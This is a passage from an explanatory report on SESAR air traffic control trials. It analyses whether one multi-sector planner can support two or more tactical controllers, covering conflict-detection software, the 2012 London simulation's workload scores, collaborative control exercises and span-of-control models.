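A shorter list is an improvement only if the flights left out don't matter. The controllers in the simulation reported no problems that the new check had missed. This is encouraging because they were qualified and knew the airspace, but a measured miss rate would be stronger evidence.

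Controllers can report a problem the software missed only if they notice it. If the software fails to highlight a flight, the planner has little reason to look at it, so the tactical controller is most likely to find the problem. That controller may turn one of the aircraft, as controllers do many times an hour, without asking whether the planner's software should have caught the problem earlier. The miss may also go unnoticed because the two aircraft pass safely by luck or the run ends before they meet.

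To measure the miss rate, researchers would need an independent list of the real problems, perhaps from experts who reviewed the recorded traffic afterwards. If the software caught all of *n* independent problems, researchers could be 95% confident only that its true miss rate was below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 problems. If the experts would have recognised only half the misses, the limit would rise to about 2%.

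### When the software accepted the offer itself

If software can find the offers that cause no conflict, it could also accept them and leave the planner with the rest. SESAR researchers tried this in a 2010 simulation. Automatic acceptance removed much of the routine work, but it also lowered the planners' awareness of the traffic.

When planners check a flight, they learn where it is going and which aircraft it will pass, and they may remember this when a tactical controller asks for help ten minutes later. If the software accepts 15 of 22 offers, the planner has checked only seven flights, which are likely to be the difficult ones. To find a new level for any of those seven, the planner needs to know about the other 15.

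A conflict-free level can also create work for the tactical controller. Suppose the software accepts an arrival at flight level 340 because no other aircraft will come near it there. The arrival has to leave East at 260 for its destination, so the tactical controller must bring it down through seven other levels. At 2,000 feet a minute, the descent takes four minutes and covers 30 nautical miles. A planner who knew that East was full of crossing traffic might have asked the previous sector to start the descent earlier.

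Ten offers may each be free of conflict with everything the software has already accepted, yet together be more than the tactical controller can manage. A human planner can refuse the tenth because the controller is busy, but software that checks only for conflicts would accept it.

Standing agreements also let flights cross without discussion, but they do not seem to cause the same trouble, perhaps because the planner knows roughly what each flight will do without studying it. Whoever wrote the agreement also had a chance to consider the tactical controllers' work. An offer that happens to be conflict-free, by contrast, could be at any level and need any kind of climb or descent afterwards.

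The developers revised automatic acceptance for the 2012 simulation. In later SESAR work, the SESAR Joint Undertaking describes a function called Integrated Coordination, which automatically assesses certain types of traffic offered at the entry boundary. Limiting it to certain types makes sense if those flights' later climbs and descents are routine. Because the function assesses offers, it can leave the decision to accept them with the planner. A planner who accepts an offer after seeing that it is conflict-free has at least looked at the flight, but one who clicks "accept" on 15 such offers in a row may learn little more than if the software had accepted them.

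### Too many strips and a slow display

The London controllers used electronic flight strips, small on-screen panels that each show one flight's callsign, route, levels and times. When a planner covered two sectors, strips accumulated on the planner's display.

The size of the pile depends on how fast strips arrive and how long they stay:

average number of strips = strips arriving per minute × minutes each strip stays

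If 22 flights arrive in two sectors in half an hour and each strip stays on the display for 20 minutes, the planner has an average of about 15 strips on the screen. A planner for one sector with 12 flights would have 8. The planner can't control how many flights arrive, so reducing the number of strips requires shortening the time each one stays. If each strip leaves after 8 minutes, when the planner has agreed both the entry and the exit, the average for the two sectors falls to about 6.

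But removing strips can cause the same loss of awareness as automatic acceptance. If a tactical controller later changes a flight's level at the internal boundary, its strip must reappear, or the planner may not find out in time to renegotiate the exit level.

Another fault was that the display of surrounding traffic could take up to 25 seconds to appear. A planner who waited that long for each of 20 offers in half an hour would lose more than eight minutes, which could cancel much of the time saved by the shorter lists. Most planners would stop opening the display, and would then have to judge a level without seeing the traffic around it. The delay matters much less for the plan itself, which looks ten minutes ahead, because an aircraft flies only about three miles in 25 seconds.

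A faster computer or better code could presumably fix the delay, so it is weak evidence about whether one planner can support two tactical controllers. But the delay may have lowered the planners' ratings, which reflect both the software and the division of work.

### How much should the planner see?

Designers still have to choose between showing every possible problem and showing only the likely ones. The Conflict Risk Display constantly shows a complete list, within its two groups. SESAR Joint Undertaking describes another tool for planners, the Conflict Organiser and Signaller, from around 2016. It detects only the most probable conflicts in the next 20 minutes, to minimise false detections. A separate tool covers the shorter period in which the tactical controller works.

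A simple model illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose the error in the predicted distance between two aircraft follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four nautical miles, so that about two thirds of predictions are right to within four miles. If the software predicts that the aircraft will pass 15 miles apart, the chance that they will come within five miles is less than 1%. At a predicted 10 miles it is about 11%, and at 5 miles about a half. A planner who sees every pair predicted to pass within 15 miles will rarely miss a conflict but will spend time on many pairs that would have passed safely. Cutting the threshold to 10 miles shortens the list but leaves a few conflicts for the tactical controller to solve later.

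The best threshold for listing conflicts depends on who has time to spare. If the planner is nearly overloaded and the tactical controllers are not, a short list of probable conflicts is better. If the tactical controllers are under more pressure, the planner should see more possible conflicts and remove doubtful aircraft pairs early. A 1P-2T team can be in either state at different times of day, so a fixed threshold will be a compromise.

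Predictions are also less useful where many aircraft are climbing or descending, because small differences in weight, wind or pilot technique change where an aircraft reaches each level. The SESAR Joint Undertaking found that medium-term conflict detection no longer worked efficiently in lower airspace, up to flight level 100, and that tactical controllers seemed to need their own assistance tool there. This is another obstacle to using a shared planner near airports, since the software would save much less checking there than it does in the cruise.

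## Workload in the 2012 London simulation

The simulation of London planners' new checking software, known as VP-304, was also Europe's main test of whether one planner can support two tactical controllers (1P-2T). SESAR Joint Undertaking describes it as a full-scale V3 validation, so much of the case for introducing the 1P-2T team depends on it. The shared planners usually reported no more work than the planner of a combined sector, and often slightly more than the busier of two separate planners. These results are encouraging for a team with one fewer planner, but they come from a small number of controllers, and only the shared planners had the new software.

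### Eight controllers and 43 runs

Eight NATS controllers took part over 12 days, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking. They completed 43 runs with three groups of London sectors. The researchers compared 17 matched pairs of runs, each with one run using a shared planner and one using a conventional team. They used some of the other runs to try out single controllers.

In eight pairs, the conventional team was one tactical controller and one planner working the combined sectors. In the other nine, the sectors were split between two tactical controllers, each with their own planner. Everyone rated their workload during the run on the ISA scale, from 1 (under-used) to 5 (excessive), and the researchers compared the median score for each run.

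| Conventional team | Its controllers | Controllers with a shared planner | Pairs of runs | Shared planner's median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined sectors | 2 | 3 | 8 | Same or lower in 7, higher in 1 |
| Split sectors | 4 | 3 | 9 | No higher than the busier planner's in 4, one point higher in 5 |

A supervisor would use the combined-sector comparison when deciding whether to add a second tactical controller, since it shows how that change alone affects the planner. The split-sector comparison would help in deciding whether one person should take over the work of two planners, which is the only one of the two changes that saves a controller.

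### Compared with a combined sector

The shared planner's median score was higher than the combined-sector planner's in only one pair out of eight, although the shared planner should in theory have had slightly more work. Both cover the same airspace and flights, but the shared planner also manages an internal boundary. In the earlier example of two sectors with 10 flights in common, the shared planner had to choose 10 internal levels in addition to reaching 28 agreements with other planners.

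The new software could explain this if it saved at least as much time as the internal boundary added. Standing agreements may also have fixed many of the flight levels at that boundary in advance.

Another possibility is that the planner of the combined sector had extra work helping its only tactical controller, who needs a lot of help when the sector is nearly full. Splitting the tactical work gives each tactical controller fewer aircraft, so they may ask the planner for less help. If this is the main reason, the result should hold even without new software, but only when the combined sector's tactical controller is close to the limit. In light traffic, that controller would need little help anyway, so splitting the sector would only add to the planner's work by creating an internal boundary.

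ISA is also a coarse scale. A planner who does 15% more work may still rate it "comfortable", which would leave the median unchanged. Equal medians therefore show that the work felt similar, but the amount of work may have differed.

### Compared with two separate planners

The second comparison is less favourable to the shared planner, whose workload score was one point higher in five of the nine pairs. The significance of one point depends on the starting score. A rise from 2 to 3 takes a planner from "relaxed" to "comfortable", which a manager might welcome as a better use of the planner's time, but a rise from 3 to 4 means the planner spent at least half the run under high workload.

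The researchers compared the shared planner with the busier of the two separate planners. This is a reasonable test for overload, because it shows whether the shared planner has more work than one person already handles at the centre, but it is a lenient test of how much work sharing adds. If the separate planners had scored 3 and 1, a shared planner who scored 3 would count as no busier, despite having taken on all the work of the planner who scored 1.

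Short periods of high workload, which may not affect the median, became more common. In one run, the shared planner gave nine more high workload scores than the busier separate planner, the largest increase in the exercise. If controllers gave a score every two minutes for an hour, this would represent 18 extra minutes of high workload.

The effect of the 18 minutes of high workload scores also depends on whether they were consecutive. The planner could probably catch up between them if they were scattered through the hour. In one block, they would have left two tactical controllers without much support for 18 minutes, perhaps when both needed it. In a real centre, the supervisor might have brought in a second planner by then. Runs like this can therefore help centres judge when to stop using one planner for two controllers, and would be more useful if the time of each high score were reported.

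### The tactical controllers

Each tactical controller had roughly half as much airspace to watch as in a combined sector, so their workload should be lower whoever does the planning. It could be higher than in split sectors, because the controllers had the same airspace and traffic but two of them shared one planner.

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Sector Team Operations* (2012), a short summary of the exercise, reports that workload per flight was lower, partly because flights needed less tactical intervention, and that work was better distributed within the teams. The lower workload per flight is plausible if planners with better software removed more conflicts before the aircraft arrived in the sector. But a controller's total workload, which is more important for judging safety, can rise even when workload per flight falls, if the controller handles more flights.

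The summary is more favourable than the planners' scores. It states that the team reduced workload but omits that this depends on what the team is compared with. It also attributes part of the reduction to the automatic calculation of the best order for arrivals, which has little to do with how many tactical controllers share a planner. The list may describe the benefits SESAR expected from a wider group of changes to sector teams, with the London exercise as one example.

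The same summary lists a significant reduction in costs, because a centre could match its staff to the traffic more closely. The exercise could support this only indirectly. It tested whether three controllers could do the work of four during a run, but not how many hours a day a centre could use three instead of four.

### "Viable in suitable traffic"

Six of the eight participants called the concept viable in suitable traffic. That condition is reasonable, because a supervisor would never choose the team for unsuitable traffic.

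The researchers judged success on the runs whose traffic the participants considered suitable. This is a problem because a controller who has just struggled through a run has good reason to call the traffic unsuitable, and the run then no longer counts against the concept. If a team works well in 12 runs out of 17 and participants call the other five unsuitable, the concept succeeds in every suitable run, but only because the runs that went badly were excluded. The result then shows little about how well the concept works.

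A supervisor has to make the same judgement from a forecast, before the traffic arrives. A better test would therefore have a supervisor from outside the team decide, from the predicted traffic for each run, whether to use a shared planner. The researchers would then count every run the supervisor had approved, including those that went badly. If the supervisor approved 14 of the 17 runs and the team coped in 12 of those, a centre would know that the team had needed rescuing in about one in seven approved runs. It would also know that the supervisor had identified only three of the five bad runs from the forecasts.

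The sample was also small, with six of eight controllers agreeing. If the eight had been chosen at random, the share of all London controllers who would agree could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. They probably weren't, because controllers who join a 12-day trial of a new idea are likely to be more curious about it than their colleagues.

### Only the shared planner had new tools

The largest problem with the design is that the shared planners had the new software and the planners in the conventional teams did not. Any difference in workload scores could therefore be due to the software, the sharing of a planner, or both.

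| | Old planning tools | New planning tools |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planners | Tested | Not compared |
| Shared planner | Not compared | Tested |

In five of the nine comparisons with split sectors, the shared planner's workload score was one point higher than a conventional planner's. This could mean that sharing a planner adds one point and the new software has no effect. It could also mean that sharing adds two points and the software lowers any planner's workload by one. The first explanation would be much better for a centre that already has good tools, because sharing its planners would add one point of workload instead of two.

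American researchers had dealt with this in 2006 and 2009 by giving both kinds of team the same tools. The London researchers had a practical reason to do otherwise, since NATS had to decide whether to replace its existing way of working with a package of new tools and a new team. Comparing that package with current practice was right for that decision. The ATM Master Plan also treats the two as a package, stating that unless the planning tools improve, the shared planner's workload will stay comfortable only in fairly low traffic.

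The exercise cannot be used to compare the shared planner with two conventional planners who have the same software. If the software produced most of the benefit, it would help conventional planners too, and a centre might prefer to buy it and keep both planners. Staff would cost more, but each planner would have time to help a tactical controller.

The missing tests make it much harder to predict results at another centre, whose tools may be better or worse than London's. They matter less for judging whether the shared planner was overloaded, because a median of 3 indicates a comfortable workload whatever the reason for it. The tactical controllers' results should also be less affected, because their iFACTS tools were already in operational use. However, a planner with better software may have sent them easier traffic.

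### Telephones, military flights and faulty software

The simulation simplified telephone work and coordination with the military, which probably made the shared planner's job look easier than it would be. Calls are the part of planning that one person has to do one at a time. If two planners each spend 10 minutes an hour on the telephone, each is unavailable to other callers a sixth of the time, but a single planner taking all the calls would be unavailable a third of the time.

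The delay grows faster than the number of calls. If calls arrive at random and vary in length in the usual way, the average wait is:

average wait = average call length × *b* / (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of time the planner spends on calls. With 30-second calls, the average wait rises from 6 seconds with separate planners to 15 seconds with a shared one. That is still short, but some callers will wait much longer, and the tactical controllers sitting beside the planner also have to wait. Sharing would remove the calls between the two planners, which would offset some of the added waiting.

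Military flights would add calls that are hard to plan for. They often cross the main civil routes instead of following them, and may need a block of levels at short notice. If such a flight crosses both sectors, a shared planner can coordinate it in one conversation, while separate planners might need two. If each sector has its own military traffic, the shared planner handles both sets of calls. NASA's Ames laboratory had found with its own telephone system that coordination creates work that a simpler simulation leaves out, so the London workload scores may be too low.

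The software faults worked in the other direction, because the slow traffic display and the crowded strips probably raised the shared planners' workload scores.

There is no reason to expect the effects of the faults and the missing telephone work to cancel out, because their sizes are unknown and they affect different sectors. Realistic telephone work would add the most workload in sectors with many military crossings, while a faster display would reduce workload most in sectors with a steady stream of ordinary overflights.

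### What 17 pairs can show

The samples were too small for significance tests on the 1P-2T team. To see how small, suppose the type of team makes no difference, so the shared planner's score in any pair is equally likely to be higher or lower.

For combined sectors, the most favourable reading is that the score was lower in all seven of the good pairs, with no ties. Even then, a result at least as one-sided as seven to one, in either direction, would happen by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. If most of the seven were ties, which is likely on a five-point scale, very few pairs would be left to test.

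For split sectors, the data are compatible with either a real increase in workload or none, because "no higher" in four of the nine pairs could mean tied or lower scores. If all four were ties, the other five all showed higher workload with the shared planner, and a result that one-sided would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If all four were lower scores, the result is five against four, as close to even as nine pairs can get.

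The same eight people also produced all 17 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. One controller who gives high scores to any unfamiliar job could raise several of the shared planner's results. Using the same person as planner in both runs of a pair would reduce this problem, but that person would then see similar traffic twice and might remember where the difficult part was.

Twelve days of simulation with qualified controllers on realistic London sectors would probably have revealed a plainly unworkable team, and most participants thought the team was workable. The simulation is much weaker evidence that the difference in workload was small or that there was none. Finding no extra work in nine pairs is not enough for a centre that needs to know whether its planners will be overloaded for five minutes in every hour.

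### Would more practice have helped?

Three of the eight participants had prior experience, and they scored the concept better than the other five. The researchers argued that more practice would have improved everyone's scores. This is reasonable, because the controllers had worked in conventional teams for years and in this one for only days. If each of the 17 comparisons used a different run with a shared planner, and the participants took equal turns, each person would have had about two turns as planner, which is little practice for a new job with new software.

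Experience doesn't explain all of the support, though. Only three participants were experienced, so at least three of the five newcomers must have been among the six who called the concept viable.

The difference between the two groups may also have other causes. Controllers who had worked on the idea before may have liked it from the start, or helped to shape it and wanted it to succeed. They may have known the sectors better, or worked in the group of sectors that best suited a shared planner. With groups of three and five people, a difference would be unlikely to occur by chance only if every experienced participant scored the concept above every newcomer. Even that would happen by chance about 2% of the time, because there are 56 ways to choose three people out of eight.

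The scores from the 12 days could provide an easy first check on whether practice was the reason. If it was, the newcomers' scores should have moved towards those of the experienced participants between their early and late runs. Their scores in conventional teams should have stayed about the same, since they had nothing to learn there. The researchers would have to allow for differences in traffic, and two turns each may be too few to show a trend.

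A proper test would begin with controllers who had never used the concept. Researchers would choose half of them at random for several weeks of practice with a shared planner, then have everyone work the same traffic in teams with and without one. Random selection would prevent the keenest controllers from getting the most practice. Both kinds of team should have the new planning tools, which would remove the main fault in the 2012 comparison.

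The researchers should count high scores in this test as well as compare medians. Practice will probably make a planner quicker at checking levels and reading the display, which should lower the typical score. But it can't shorten a call with a neighbouring controller who disagrees, or let the planner answer two tactical controllers at once. If such situations caused most of the extra high scores in London, experienced shared planners would have a comfortable median but still be overloaded at the same times as new ones.

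## Transferring flights without agreeing every boundary crossing

In the London simulation, every flight still needed an agreed level when it passed from one tactical controller to the other. Two tactical controllers share one internal boundary, and each further controller adds at least one more. SESAR's proposed solution was collaborative control, in which flights cross internal boundaries without an agreed level unless someone expects a problem. Researchers have tried it in a tabletop exercise, a simulation and at least one later exercise, but their published summaries contain no measurements of how much work it saves.

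### How the internal levels add up

Suppose 20 flights in half an hour cross a whole area from west to east. The planner needs 40 agreements with neighbouring planners, one for each entry and exit, however many sectors the area contains. The number of internal levels does depend on the sectors. If they form a row and have no standing agreements:

planner's decisions = 2*F* + (*n* − 1) × *F*

Here *F* is the number of flights and *n* is the number of sectors. The planner has to set 20 internal levels with two sectors, 40 with three and 80 with five. With five sectors, these levels make up two thirds of the planner's decisions. Changing one level can also require a change to the next, so the planner may have more levels to revise in a longer row of sectors.

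The SESAR Joint Undertaking concluded that agreeing boundary crossings would become unsustainable for one planner as the team grew, unless standing agreements covered most crossings. This is a forecast, because its project tested the ordinary method with only two tactical controllers. SESAR intended larger teams to use collaborative control.

### Two versions of the idea

In the "unplanned boundaries" version, one planner covers the whole area and sets a target for each flight, such as its exit level. The ATM Master Plan allows the tactical controllers to clear flights into one another's sectors, and to control them there, without asking first. They add a restriction only when a separation problem or traffic management requires it. The plan also requires software that shows controllers conflicts beyond their own sectors.

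The other version, "planned boundaries", keeps a crossing condition for every flight but treats it as a default. A tactical controller can ignore the default without calling the next sector if the traffic allows something better. According to the ATM Master Plan, this version doesn't change how planners are arranged, so each sector can keep its own. It might therefore give aircraft smoother climbs and save some telephone calls without reducing the number of planners. The unplanned version is more relevant to a shared planner because only that version removes the job of setting internal levels.

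Controllers also need to know which parts of a neighbour's sector they can use. *Improving Flight Efficiency by Addressing Airspace Constraints*, a page from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, describes a system that reserves the airspace a sector's own flights are likely to need and leaves the rest free for other controllers. For example, if Middle's flights will all stay above flight level 370 for the next ten minutes, West's controller could send a flight into Middle at 360. NATS suggests that similar tools might eventually let civil and military controllers work in the same airspace, so fewer areas would have to be set aside for occasional military use.

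### One flight through three sectors

A flight enters West at flight level 280 and will pass through Middle and East, each 50 nautical miles across. The pilot wants to climb to flight level 360. The aircraft flies at 450 knots and should climb at 1,000 feet a minute, so an uninterrupted climb would take eight minutes and cover 60 nautical miles.

Under co-ordinated boundaries, the planner agrees the entry at 280 and the exit at 360 with the neighbouring planners, then sets a level for each internal boundary. Between West and Middle, a cautious planner might choose 320, which the aircraft can reach in time even if it climbs at only 700 feet a minute. Between Middle and East, the planner chooses 360. West's controller clears the flight to 320, which it reaches after 30 miles, and it then flies level for 20 more. Middle's controller clears it to 360, which it reaches 80 miles after entering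 West.

Under collaborative control with unplanned boundaries, the planner makes the same two outside agreements but sets no levels for the internal boundaries. West's controller checks the predicted climb against traffic in West and Middle, finds no conflict, and clears the flight straight to flight level 360. The flight is still climbing when it crosses into Middle at about flight level 347, a level nobody chose in advance.

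| | Co-ordinated boundaries | Planned boundaries, default bypassed | Unplanned boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements at the outer boundaries | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Internal levels set in advance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Instructions to climb | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance flown before reaching 360 | 80 miles | 60 miles | 60 miles |

Suppose another aircraft is due to cross the route at flight level 350, just inside Middle. The software predicts a conflict with the climb, so the controllers for West and Middle have to talk. They agree that the flight will level off at 340 until the other aircraft has passed. The flight needs two instructions to climb after all, and two tactical controllers have spent time talking to each other.

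How much work the method saves therefore depends on how often a crossing needs a conversation. If setting an internal level takes 10 seconds and a conversation takes 40 seconds from each of two people, the team saves time only when fewer than one crossing in eight needs a conversation. Even then, some of the remaining work moves from the planner to the tactical controllers, which is a disadvantage if they are already the busiest people in the team.

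### Who keeps the aircraft apart?

An agreed level at a boundary also divides responsibility. West's controller has to deliver the flight at 320, and Middle's controller can plan other traffic expecting it at that level. Without an agreed level, the two controllers need another rule for dividing responsibility.

For planned boundaries, the ATM Master Plan makes a controller who departs from the default plan solely responsible for ensuring separation. If West's controller clears the flight to climb through the boundary at 347, that controller must keep it clear of Middle's traffic, but can't speak to Middle's aircraft because they are on a different frequency. If the flight comes into conflict with one of them, West's controller can turn or level off only the climbing flight, or must call Middle for help.

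Middle's controller could also create the conflict afterwards by clearing another aircraft into the path of the climb. The toolset is meant to prevent this by showing every controller concerned the effects of an instruction. A sensible rule would require whoever gives the later instruction to fit it around the earlier one, although two controllers acting within a few seconds of each other might both believe they were first.

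The ATM Master Plan's short definition has no equivalent rule for unplanned boundaries. The planner could take some of the responsibility, but then the planner and a tactical controller might both start solving the same conflict, or each might leave it to the other. NASA's planners had also faced the risk of duplicated work when dealing with overloads.

### When the software gets it wrong

A fixed level gives some protection against bad predictions. Suppose an aircraft at flight level 330 is due to cross the route of the climbing flight at the boundary between West and Middle. The software predicts that the climbing flight will be at 347, 1,700 feet higher, so it reports no problem. If the climbing flight gains 800 feet a minute instead of 1,000, it will be at about 333, 300 feet above the other aircraft. Under co-ordinated boundaries, it would have been level at 320 at either rate of climb,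 the required 1,000 feet below the other aircraft.

The error does not necessarily lead to a loss of separation. The software can correct its prediction as the radar shows the slower climb, and the tactical controllers may notice the problem themselves. But they would have to solve it late, and possibly on two frequencies. The fixed level would have prevented the problem even if nobody knew the prediction was wrong.

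A complete failure of the software would be harder to handle. Controllers using planned boundaries could return to the default levels, but unplanned boundaries have no internal levels to return to. The team would have to agree a level for every flight about to cross, just when it had lost the tools for checking those levels. A centre would probably need emergency levels prepared in advance and enough spare capacity to start using them.

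As with the planner's checking software, missing fewer conflicts means accepting more false alarms. Each false alarm here can require a conversation, so too many would bring back the coordination that the method is supposed to remove. False alarms also increase faster than traffic. Ten flights form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so doubling the traffic in the same airspace roughly doubles the number of possible conflicts per flight. Collaborative control is therefore likely to save the least work per flight in the busiest hours.

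### Whiteboards in Barcelona

SESAR ran its first test over five working days in December 2013 at the Barcelona control centre. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes the setup as a table with a map and model aircraft, and a row of large whiteboards along the wall. Controllers from Britain, Portugal and Spain took part. Three acted as tactical controllers, one acted as the shared planner, and another played the pilots.

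Two experts on the concept took the place of conflict detection software, writing the predicted conflicts on the whiteboards. When a controller wanted to know what would happen if a flight took a different level or route, the experts sketched the answer on a prepared sheet of paper.

The researchers had chosen difficult airspace. It ran from flight level 250 to 465, and much of the traffic was climbing from or descending to Barcelona and the Balearic Islands, across north-south and east-west cruising routes. Flights to and from Palma also came in bunches because tour operators used the airport as a hub and timed their arrivals and departures together.

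The SESAR Joint Undertaking considers that the exercise proved the concept feasible, though it says the exercise allowed no conclusions about capacity or efficiency. A tabletop exercise can show whether people understand their roles and whom they need to talk to, but not whether they could do so quickly enough with real aircraft, because the game can pause while they work. The two experts were also unlikely to make the mistakes that software makes with climb rates and wind.

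The exercise showed that the controllers' decisions depended heavily on having predictions and believing them. The researchers also revised the procedures using feedback from the exercise on how the roles worked together, but the concept remained at V1.

### The terminal-airspace simulation

The next test was the first real-time simulation of collaborative control with working software. It took place in terminal airspace, the area around airports, with traffic of medium density and complexity. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the researchers ran it on a platform that another project was using to test controller tools. They judged the results only qualitatively because the concept was still at an early stage.

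The controllers' feedback supported the claims that aircraft would need fewer clearances (instructions to pilots) on the way to the exit from the area, and that a centre could use one planner for several tactical controllers. The project's report treats these opinions as confirmation of the expected benefits, but the researchers did not measure whether clearances or staffing fell.

Researchers could have measured the number of clearances fairly easily by running the same traffic with and without agreed internal levels and counting the instructions each flight received before it reached its exit level. Staffing needs are harder to measure because the researchers chose how many people took part. As in London, a fair test would need a conventional team with the same software.

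The controllers' opinion still has some value, since they had used the method with moving traffic and could have found it unworkable. But a controller who clears a flight for one long climb instead of two short ones may notice giving one fewer instruction more readily than the extra checking that the long climb required.

The researchers recommended further work on unwanted conflict warnings in denser traffic, so the expected problem with false alarms had apparently begun even in medium traffic. They also wanted to study what information each role needed and try other layouts, such as internal sectors side by side, which suggests that the simulated sectors were mainly stacked. The project rated the concept at V1, with some of the work for V2 complete.

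### PJ.10-01c: a planner who also looks for conflicts

SESAR 2020 continued the work as solution PJ.10-01c, with ENAIRE in Spain developing unplanned boundaries and NATS developing planned ones. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* describes an ENAIRE exercise, apparently in 2018 or earlier, that tested unplanned boundaries with different numbers of staff. The exercise found that the shared planner needed to help detect and resolve conflicts throughout the area, but that other tactical tasks should stay with the tactical controllers.

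This finding weakens the staffing argument. Collaborative control frees the planner from setting internal levels, but ENAIRE's planner had to take on part of another job, which grows with the traffic in every sector. The planner has less work overall only if the added task takes less time than setting levels did. The summary gives no workload scores, traffic levels or team sizes, so we can't tell whether this was the case.

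NATS designed its version for very complex terminal airspace and planned an exercise for January 2019, but CORDIS reports no result from it. The two organisations combined their methods into a single concept with many shared requirements. CORDIS's *Controller Tools and Team Organisation for the Provision of Separation* lists the solution's V2 documents as a set of operational requirements, a technical specification and a cost-benefit analysis. It lists a validation report for another solution in the same project, but not for this one.

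### PJ.10-W2-70: the version that lost its project

The second wave of SESAR 2020 separated the two versions again. CORDIS's *PJ.10 W2 Separation Management and Controller Tools* lists unplanned boundaries under solution PJ.10-W2-70, along with any unfinished en route work on the shared planner. Planned boundaries became part of PJ.10-W2-73.

Only the planned version seems to have gone ahead. PJ.10-W2-70 is missing from the SESAR Joint Undertaking's list of solutions that the second-wave project addressed between December 2019 and March 2023, and from the project's deliverables on CORDIS. The only project linked to it in the ATM Master Plan is the one that maintains the plan. PJ.10-W2-70 therefore appears to have produced no exercise, no figures and no advance in maturity.

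NATS led the work on planned boundaries and intended to have operational controllers test a working prototype in spring 2022. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the first half of 2023, reports exercises for every other solution in the project. For collaborative control, it mentions only workshops and software development. But the deliverables include a validation report, so there may have been a test. CORDIS gives the maturity as "V2-ongoing", while the SESAR Joint Undertaking's page on the solution gives V1. Both ratings could be correct if the concept had started V2 but not completed it.

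The benefits listed for the solution in 2023 were smoother flight profiles and less work for controllers, again without measurements. Even if NATS eventually measures both, the results will provide little evidence about staffing, because planned boundaries don't require a shared planner. The most recent known test of a single planner with unplanned boundaries is still ENAIRE's.

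## How many tactical controllers one planner can support

A planner's span of control is the number of tactical controllers the planner can acceptably support. The evidence supports a span of two. SESAR's researchers thought three or four might work in some airspace, but their project ended before they could test this, and the public summaries of later work contain no workload figures for larger teams. More recently, researchers have studied whether a sector needs a separate planner at all.

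### Two tested, three or four expected

In the London simulation, teams of one planner and two tactical controllers worked nine sectors in various combinations. The SESAR Joint Undertaking concluded that such a team can safely handle significant traffic if the planner has suitable tools. It said only that three or four tactical controllers with one planner "might well be feasible", depending on the airspace.

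The London measurements don't support a limit of four over three or five, so the number seems to be the researchers' judgement. They published a first description of how the larger team would work and what its computer system would need. They also recommended testing it in light, medium and heavy traffic, and in airspace where standing agreements already fix most crossings. They mainly doubted whether one planner could keep up with the growing number of internal crossings, the problem that collaborative control is meant to solve.

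The planner's software also has to do more in a larger team. The London researchers found that its filters had to match the controllers' responsibilities closely, sometimes down to the procedures of a single sector. A planner with four sectors needs four sets of filter rules, all of them correct. If one set were badly tuned, its false alarms would fill the display and distract the planner from the other three sectors.

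Licensing and desk layout also limit how many tactical controllers one planner can support. According to the eATM Portal's *New staffing configuration/ Multi Sector Planner in TMA/eTMA*, which covers airspace near airports, a centre that puts two or more tactical controllers under one planner has to review the planner's licence and the layout of the workplace. Controllers qualify for particular sectors, so a planner for four sectors has to know all four. In a row of desks, a planner can sit beside only two tactical controllers. A third would have to lean across a colleague or use the telephone to talk to the planner, who would find it harder to see when that controller was struggling.

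### What PJ.10-01a added

SESAR 2020 assigned the question of larger teams to PJ.10-01a, its project on high-productivity team organisation. Under the eATM Portal's definition, the planner still coordinates between sectors and also helps manage the tactical controllers' workload, so that no critical situation reaches them when they can't deal with it.

The project started in extended terminal airspace, where flights descend from the cruise towards an airport or climb away from one. According to CORDIS, the first exercise there took place in November 2018. The controllers were interested in the idea, the researchers saw potential to lower costs, and nobody found a major obstacle to introducing it in complex extended terminal airspace within a few years. A second exercise was due in May 2019, and a similar one was expected for en route airspace.

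CORDIS does not give the number of tactical controllers per planner, the amount of traffic they handled, their workload ratings or the money the team might save. The participants' interest is also a weak result, because the London controllers had already shown the same interest in a team with two tactical controllers, and that result came with workload scores.

ENAV, Italy's air navigation service provider, postponed its exercise, and the project revised its scope to reflect "the actual status" of multi-sector planning. This may mean that some centres had begun using shared planners before the research on larger teams was complete. The project also raised its target from an earlier stage to V3. The V3 package listed on CORDIS includes operational requirements, a technical specification and a cost-benefit analysis, but no validation report.

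Research on multi-sector planners in en route airspace may not have been finished. CORDIS's *H2020 SESAR IR VLD WAVE2 10 2019*, the call for the second wave of projects, allowed for work on a planner with "two or more" tactical controllers en route, in case the first wave did not complete it. That work passed to solution PJ.10-W2-70, which seems never to have gone ahead.

In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's simulation of collaborative control in terminal airspace, controllers thought that one planner could support several of them, but the simulation added no other evidence on this question. The evidence that one planner can support three or four tactical controllers is therefore mostly opinion.

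### A planner's hour

A simple model shows why a third tactical controller could be a bigger step than the second. It adds up the planner's work in an hour and divides it by the 3,600 seconds available:

busy share = [*B*(1 − *a*)*t* + *I* × *u* + *n* × *s*] / 3600

The first term covers coordination with neighbouring planners. *B* is the number of outer-boundary crossings per hour, *a* is the share that standing agreements cover, and *t* is the time in seconds that each remaining crossing takes. The second term covers the *I* internal crossings per hour, which take *u* seconds each. The third covers the help the planner gives *n* tactical controllers, at *s* seconds per controller per hour.

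All the numbers below are invented. Suppose an agreement with another planner takes 30 seconds, an internal level takes 10 seconds, and each tactical controller needs five minutes of help an hour. Each sector handles 30 to 35 flights an hour. The last column gives the total number of controllers a centre would need for 12 sectors.

| Tactical controllers per planner | Outer crossings per hour | Internal crossings per hour | Planner busy, 40% under standing agreements | Planner busy, 70% under standing agreements | Controllers for 12 sectors |
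|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 38% | 23% | 24 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 62% | 42% | 18 |
| 3 | 110 | 45 | 93% | 65% | 16 |
| 4 | 140 | 70 | 123% | 88% | 15 |

When standing agreements cover 40% of outer crossings, a planner with two tactical controllers has about 23 minutes free per hour. With three, the planner has less than five minutes free, and with four, the work would exceed the hour by nearly 14 minutes. If standing agreements cover 70%, even a planner with four tactical controllers has a little time free.

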